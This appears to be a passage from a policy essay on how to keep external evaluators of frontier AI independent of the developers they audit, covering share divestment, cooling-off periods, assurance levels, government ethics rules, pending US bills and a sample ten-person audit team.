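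Requiring confirmation is defensible, since staff can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to retract. But Apollo has to take the claim to OpenAI to get it confirmed, and if the approved list is short, managers may be able to guess who made it. Boeing's representatives had a similar problem until Congress protected their right to contact the FAA directly. Apollo is a private organisation that OpenAI invited in, so an employee who talks to it has much less protection.

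### Where the comparison with bank examiners fails

The daily work of METR's team at Anthropic resembles a resident bank examiner's. Both work among the people they check but are paid by someone else. Both also risk growing too trusting of those people, and some of METR's staff had friends at the developers before they arrived.

These outside evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners. Banks have to accept their examiners and answer their demands, whereas Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI can reject the people Transluce proposes. METR also can't order Anthropic to fix a problem, as a bank regulator could. METR may find and report as many faults as an examiner would, but whether they are corrected in time, the last factor in the formula, is almost entirely up to the company.

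Confidentiality also does more harm here than in banking. Bank examiners keep most of their findings about individual banks secret too, but they don't need public support to get a bank to act. METR's influence comes mainly from publication, so Anthropic weakens that influence when it redacts METR's evidence.

I am least persuaded by the part of the comparison where Amodei claims that embedded evaluators could verify a company's promises to slow down. They could probably notice a broken promise while they had access, but a company planning to break one would have a strong reason to narrow that access first. METR could then leave and explain why. This would embarrass the company, and customers or legislators might respond, but nobody from METR would be there to see what the company did next.

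## Rules and team designs that seek both qualities

Only a law could keep METR inside Anthropic if the company wanted it to leave. But an evaluation body can decide for itself who works on a team, what they may own and who signs the report. Most such rules weaken one of the team's ties to a developer but also reduce its expertise somewhat, and few have much evidence behind them.

### Shares, old employers and future ones

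Requiring evaluators to sell their shares sacrifices the least expertise, because they stay on the team, and it ends one financial interest. But someone who expects a developer's shares to triple may turn down a job that requires selling them. Federal officials in the United States can defer the tax on their gains when ethics rules make them sell, but METR can't offer its staff that deferral. Nobody seems to have tested whether selling shares makes an evaluator stricter.

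Recusal loses much more expertise, because it takes people off the cases they know best. Danielle Li found only a small bias in NIH committees that kept reviewers away from their colleagues' applications, but she couldn't compare them with committees that had no such rule.

An evaluation body could recover some of the lost knowledge by assigning a former OpenAI employee to Anthropic's model and a former Anthropic employee to OpenAI's. Both would know what a large training run looks like, but not who really makes the decisions at the other company. The developer might object to showing its training records to someone who recently worked for a rival. The evaluator might also be too harsh, especially if they still owned shares in the rival, so a body that uses this arrangement should make evaluators sell their shares in every developer.

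A cooling-off period before service keeps recent leavers out of evaluation until their loyalty to the developer has faded. Their knowledge fades over the same months. In an earlier invented example, an insider found 80 per cent of faults and reported 60 per cent of those, while an outsider found 40 per cent and reported 95 per cent. Suppose that the insider gradually comes to resemble the outsider. After c years away from the developer, the chances of finding a fault (d) and of reporting it (r) are

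d = 0.40 + 0.40 × 2^(−c)

r = 0.95 − 0.35 × 2^(−c/k)

The insider's extra knowledge halves every year, and their loyalty halves every k years.

| Time since leaving | Faults found | Found and reported if loyalty halves every year | Found and reported if loyalty halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 48% | 48% |
| Six months | 68% | 48% | 53% |
| One year | 60% | 47% | 52% |
| Two years | 50% | 43% | 46% |

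If examiners' loyalty to a former employer and their knowledge fade at the same rate, waiting gains almost nothing. If loyalty fades twice as fast as knowledge, the best wait is about seven months, and a two-year wait is worse than none. Nobody has measured either rate, but the two years that the OCC makes examiners wait before working on a former employer would probably be too long for AI work that depends on current training methods.

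A cooling-off period after staff leave is meant to reduce the influence of hoped-for future jobs, which seem to have swayed the patent examiners. The current team keeps its expertise, and an evaluation body could limit the harm to recruitment by paying leavers their salary during the cooling-off period. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, paying them for one year adds about a tenth to the payroll.

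A permanent ban on joining developers might give evaluators one less reason to do good work. Kempf found that analysts at Moody's became more accurate when their chances of a bank job improved.

### Time limits, public registers and signatures

A limit on how long someone may evaluate the same company is meant to keep evaluators from becoming friends with its staff. When an evaluator leaves, their knowledge of the company is lost, as bank regulators find when they rotate examiners, but the new people ask why the company does things a certain way. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic every six months, each would stay for 18 months and four would always know the company. But METR has a small staff from which to draw replacements.

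A public register of interests discloses ties without removing them, and it deters few experts, mainly those who would rather not publish their finances. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore gives some reason to doubt that readers adjust enough for disclosed interests. People estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When those advisers disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The readers of AI evaluations include companies and governments, which may be harder to mislead than the volunteers in the experiment. Journalists and rival evaluators can also use a register to look for patterns across many reports.

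Requiring evaluators to sign their reports doesn't remove their ties to AI developers, but it gives them a personal reason to resist pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence that making lead auditors sign their findings improved results in financial auditing. The effect could be weaker in AI, because a signature puts an evaluator's reputation at risk only if someone can later show that the report was wrong.

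### Protected dissent, payment and second reviews

An evaluator may be independent of the developer and still depend on a manager who isn't. Protected dissent reduces that dependence by letting team members record a disagreement without risking their jobs. It takes some time but doesn't reduce the team's expertise. The evidence for it comes mainly from places that lacked it, such as Boeing. Nobody measured whether the New York Fed's better records of disagreement improved its supervision. For AI, one workable rule would let any team member attach a signed objection to the report and let the developer redact details but not the fact that someone objected.

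The evidence on payment is stronger. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly picked about half of the factories, assigned auditors to them, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less.

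The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work all at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Engineers can also remeasure a chimney, but nobody has a reliable way to recheck an AI evaluation for missed faults. Even so, this is the most relevant experiment because it tested independence rules directly instead of inferring their value from people's careers.

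Several people want something similar for AI. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members to provide the first money. Because developers founded the Forum, someone else would have to choose the evaluators. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI took no payment for evaluating one of Google's models in August 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. So AVERI, like METR, still relies on developers for something hard to replace.

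Of these measures, only a second review by people from other fields is aimed at shared blind spots rather than at interests or loyalties. It also adds expertise rather than removing it. However, it takes more money and time, and it lets more people see confidential material, which developers will resist.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more work if audits became compulsory. The paper recommends that auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and that they examine the whole company rather than one model.

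The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating frontier AI for specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Excluding everyone who owns shares in a developer could leave too few auditors, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. The paper therefore bars only the team's lead from holding direct shares in the company under audit, and lets other members keep theirs if they disclose them.

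Cooling-off periods should apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a developer's recent employee may join the audit team as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but may not lead the team. Auditors must justify such exceptions and disclose them prominently.

The paper also defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much confidence an audit can give. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

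| Level | Time and access | Who audits, and how independent they must be | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a few internal documents | One small team; ordinary disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Accredited auditors; cooling-off periods, income from several clients, published terms | $1 million or more |
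| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data | Several auditors; fuller financial disclosure, no payment from the developer, an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice | Separately chosen teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

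A level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's word and can catch mistakes but not deliberate deception. By level 4, the auditor assumes the company might cheat. Auditors need more independence at higher levels because readers rely more on the result, and because a company willing to deceive an auditor might also be willing to win one over.

The higher levels rely much more on training records, which recent insiders are best able to interpret, so the rules are strictest at the levels where the team most needs these insiders. The paper doesn't resolve this difficulty. The exception for narrow specialists helps, but at level 3 they would be interpreting some of the most important evidence in the audit.

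The paper acknowledges a loophole in its rule, which is that a lead auditor with no ties could serve as a front for a conflicted subcontractor who does all the substantive work. It notes that this could happen under any conflict rules, and suggests that leads sign their findings. Signing would make leads more hesitant to approve work they hadn't read, but it helps less if a lead has read the work and can't tell whether it is right.

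The rule on shares also seems to apply to the wrong person. Colleagues can check much of what a lead does, but a specialist may be the only one who can interpret a training log, so it matters most that the specialist owns no shares in the developer. Some former employees can't sell their shares quickly, but an evaluation body needs only a few specialists and could look for ones who can.

The paper does not recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because evidence on the alternatives is thin. It lists insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. It also warns that audits can become a formality when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they check. It calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

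The paper cites AEF-1 as an example of rules that evaluators have already adopted. It is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on an evaluation's results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. The standard also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and decide what counts as success or failure. Evaluators wrote the standard for themselves and can enforce it only by refusing work on worse terms, which is hard for a small organisation that wants access.

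### Rules for government evaluators

Evaluators who work for a government must also follow general rules for public servants, which lawmakers designed for officials with a much wider choice of employers.

US federal officials commit a crime if they work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, though small holdings of listed shares are exempt. The ban also covers matters in which a company they are negotiating with for a job has a financial interest. Officials normally also stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Someone who joined the US centre straight from Anthropic would therefore usually be kept off tests of Anthropic's models for the first year.

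The American rules restrict future jobs much less. Officials may join a company whose models they have tested. They can never represent it before the government on the specific matter they handled, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. Neither limit has much effect on a researcher who goes back to training models.

Britain can slow such moves. Staff at the UK institute are civil servants, and for up to two years after leaving they may need approval for a new job. The government can impose a waiting period or restrict what they do in the new role. These rules have no statutory force, so a determined former employee may be able to ignore them.

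For two years after leaving, staff of the EU AI Office must tell the European Commission about any new job. The Commission can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with its interests. Under the EU's AI Act, outside experts on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. The Commission can appoint these experts to evaluate a model.

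Of the three, the American rules are the strictest on shares, and the EU has the clearest power to stop staff from moving to a developer. A government that wanted to apply the evidence from other fields would combine the two. It would also have to raise salaries, because both rules make the job less attractive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for special hiring powers and competitive pay to bring leading researchers and evaluators into a strengthened US centre.

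### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI bills that Congress was considering in December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would employ the evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

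This choice also affects which conflict rules apply. Federal evaluators would come under the criminal law on financial interests as soon as they started. That law generally doesn't cover a private verifier's staff, so Congress or the new regulator would have to write equivalent rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act directed GAO to report every year on whether auditors as a group were still independent of the companies they audit. An annual report would come too late to correct a bad audit, but it could reveal a gradual loss of independence that no single audit would show.

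Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, had earlier called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A private verifier could do that job, but a company that can choose its verifier may prefer a lenient one. ARI's proposal in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would reduce this problem. The government would do the checking first, because no private market for it exists yet, then gradually hand work over to private firms it had approved.

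Governments need money and people to check frontier AI. A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the US centre, according to LawAI. That is ten times its present budget. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which is a long time to wait for safeguards. It is still too little time to train evaluators from scratch, so many of the first government evaluators would probably come from developers.

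*A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* describes an older proposal, a model bill for a federal AI agency whose senior staff could not own AI-related stocks or have recently worked at a frontier developer. This rule would probably have kept Collin Burns out of a senior post there. The agency could still have hired recent insiders at lower levels, a division of roles similar to the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

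Other rules will lead developers to seek auditors sooner than any of these bills would. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If developers choose and pay the auditors themselves, the field will adopt the arrangement that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed moving away from by the end of that month. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 2028.

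### Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms pay for and that polices them under SEC supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

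Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA and developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recall in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

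A self-regulator could solve part of the competence problem. Industry money would let it pay higher salaries than a government department can, and developers might lend it staff and share information more readily. A common fund would also be better than letting each developer pay its own evaluator.

FINRA's independence depends partly on how many firms it oversees. There are more than 3,000, so few can expect to control it, and an examiner who annoys one has many other possible employers. A similar body for AI would get its income from a handful of developers, which would also be the main other employers for its technical staff. Those developers would share some interests, such as keeping tests short. Government supervision of the body could counter their influence only if the supervisors understood the tests well enough to notice when they were too easy.

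Thirty days is also only enough for the lowest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A review of training logs and company decisions takes months, so the body would need to start while the model was still in training. Apollo Research argues for reviewing training runs as they happen, partly because doing so doesn't delay the release.

### Staffing a ten-person evaluation

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a new model and gives an evaluation body three months, samples of its training logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. This is roughly level 2. The evaluation body has ten places to fill. A strict ban would exclude all recent insiders, defined here as people who left a developer less than two years ago.

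| Role | Recent insider? | Lost under a strict ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | No | Nothing |
| First reader of training records | Yes, from the developer under review | Knowledge of which records should exist |
| Second reader of training records | Yes, from a rival | A current sense of what a normal run looks like |
| Elicitation engineer | Allowed | Some idea of how well the developer's own staff get models to perform |
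| Reader of transcripts | Allowed | Little |
| Statistician | Not needed | Nothing |
| Biologist | Not needed | Nothing |
| Security specialist | Not needed | Little |
| Reviewer of company decisions | No | Nothing |
| Second reviewer | No | Nothing |

Ten people working for three months do 2.5 person-years of work. At $350,000 per person-year, their salaries come to $875,000, in line with the paper's estimate of $1 million or more.

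The lead could be someone who left a developer several years ago, or a scientist who learned to train models at a university. They own no shares in any developer and sign the whole report. Before signing, they must explain the findings from the training records to the second reviewer without either insider in the room, to show that they aren't just putting their name to the insiders' conclusions.

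The two insiders read the training records separately and write down their conclusions before they talk to each other. The one from the developer under review has the narrow task of saying which records should exist, asking for them, and listing any that never arrive. Both must have sold their shares in all developers, and neither may join the developer under review for a year afterwards. The former employee of the rival is included partly to disagree if an old friendship leads the first reader to accept a bad explanation for a missing log.

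A recent employee of the developer shouldn't be the one who reviews the company's decisions, because they would be judging former colleagues' conduct, often based on what those colleagues told them. An accident investigator or a former bank examiner wouldn't have that conflict but would take longer to find the right people to interview. The former employee can help by giving the reviewer a list of names, and the review's report should mention that they did.

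The elicitation engineer, the reader of transcripts, the statistician, the biologist and the security specialist each sign their own findings. The second reviewer comes from another field, works away from the developer's offices, sees the evidence before reading the lead's draft, and signs a separate opinion. Anyone on the team can attach an objection, including the two insiders, who may find that the lead has softened what they wrote.

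A hypothetical example illustrates how a strict ban could reduce the share of faults a team finds. Suppose a fifth of dangerous faults show up only in the training records. The two insiders find 80 per cent of these, while replacements who have trained only open-weight models find 40 per cent. The rest of the team finds 70 per cent of the other faults in both cases. The team then finds 72 per cent of all dangerous faults with the insiders and 64 per cent with the replacements.

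The ban would be worth having if insiders held back more than half of the faults they found and their replacements reported everything. Insiders seem unlikely to hold back that much when two of them, from rival companies, read the same records and have to sign for what they saw. It is more plausible if the team has only one insider, or if both hope to join the same developer.

A field-wide rule like this would need few recent insiders. If evaluators tested two models a year from each of five developers, they would have 20 insider places to fill, two per model, each lasting three months. Five people, one from each developer, could fill these places by spending half their time on their old employer's models and half on a rival's. They would no longer count as recent insiders after two years, so the field would have to recruit two or three new ones each year. With so few to hire, it could afford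 to pay them very well and still hold them to strict terms.

The developer would also have to hand over the records. MINT Research reports that METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI in August 2026 studying the Hugging Face break-in, under an agreed scope that left out how the models' behaviour had arisen in training. Under that scope, two of the ten people would have had almost no records to review.
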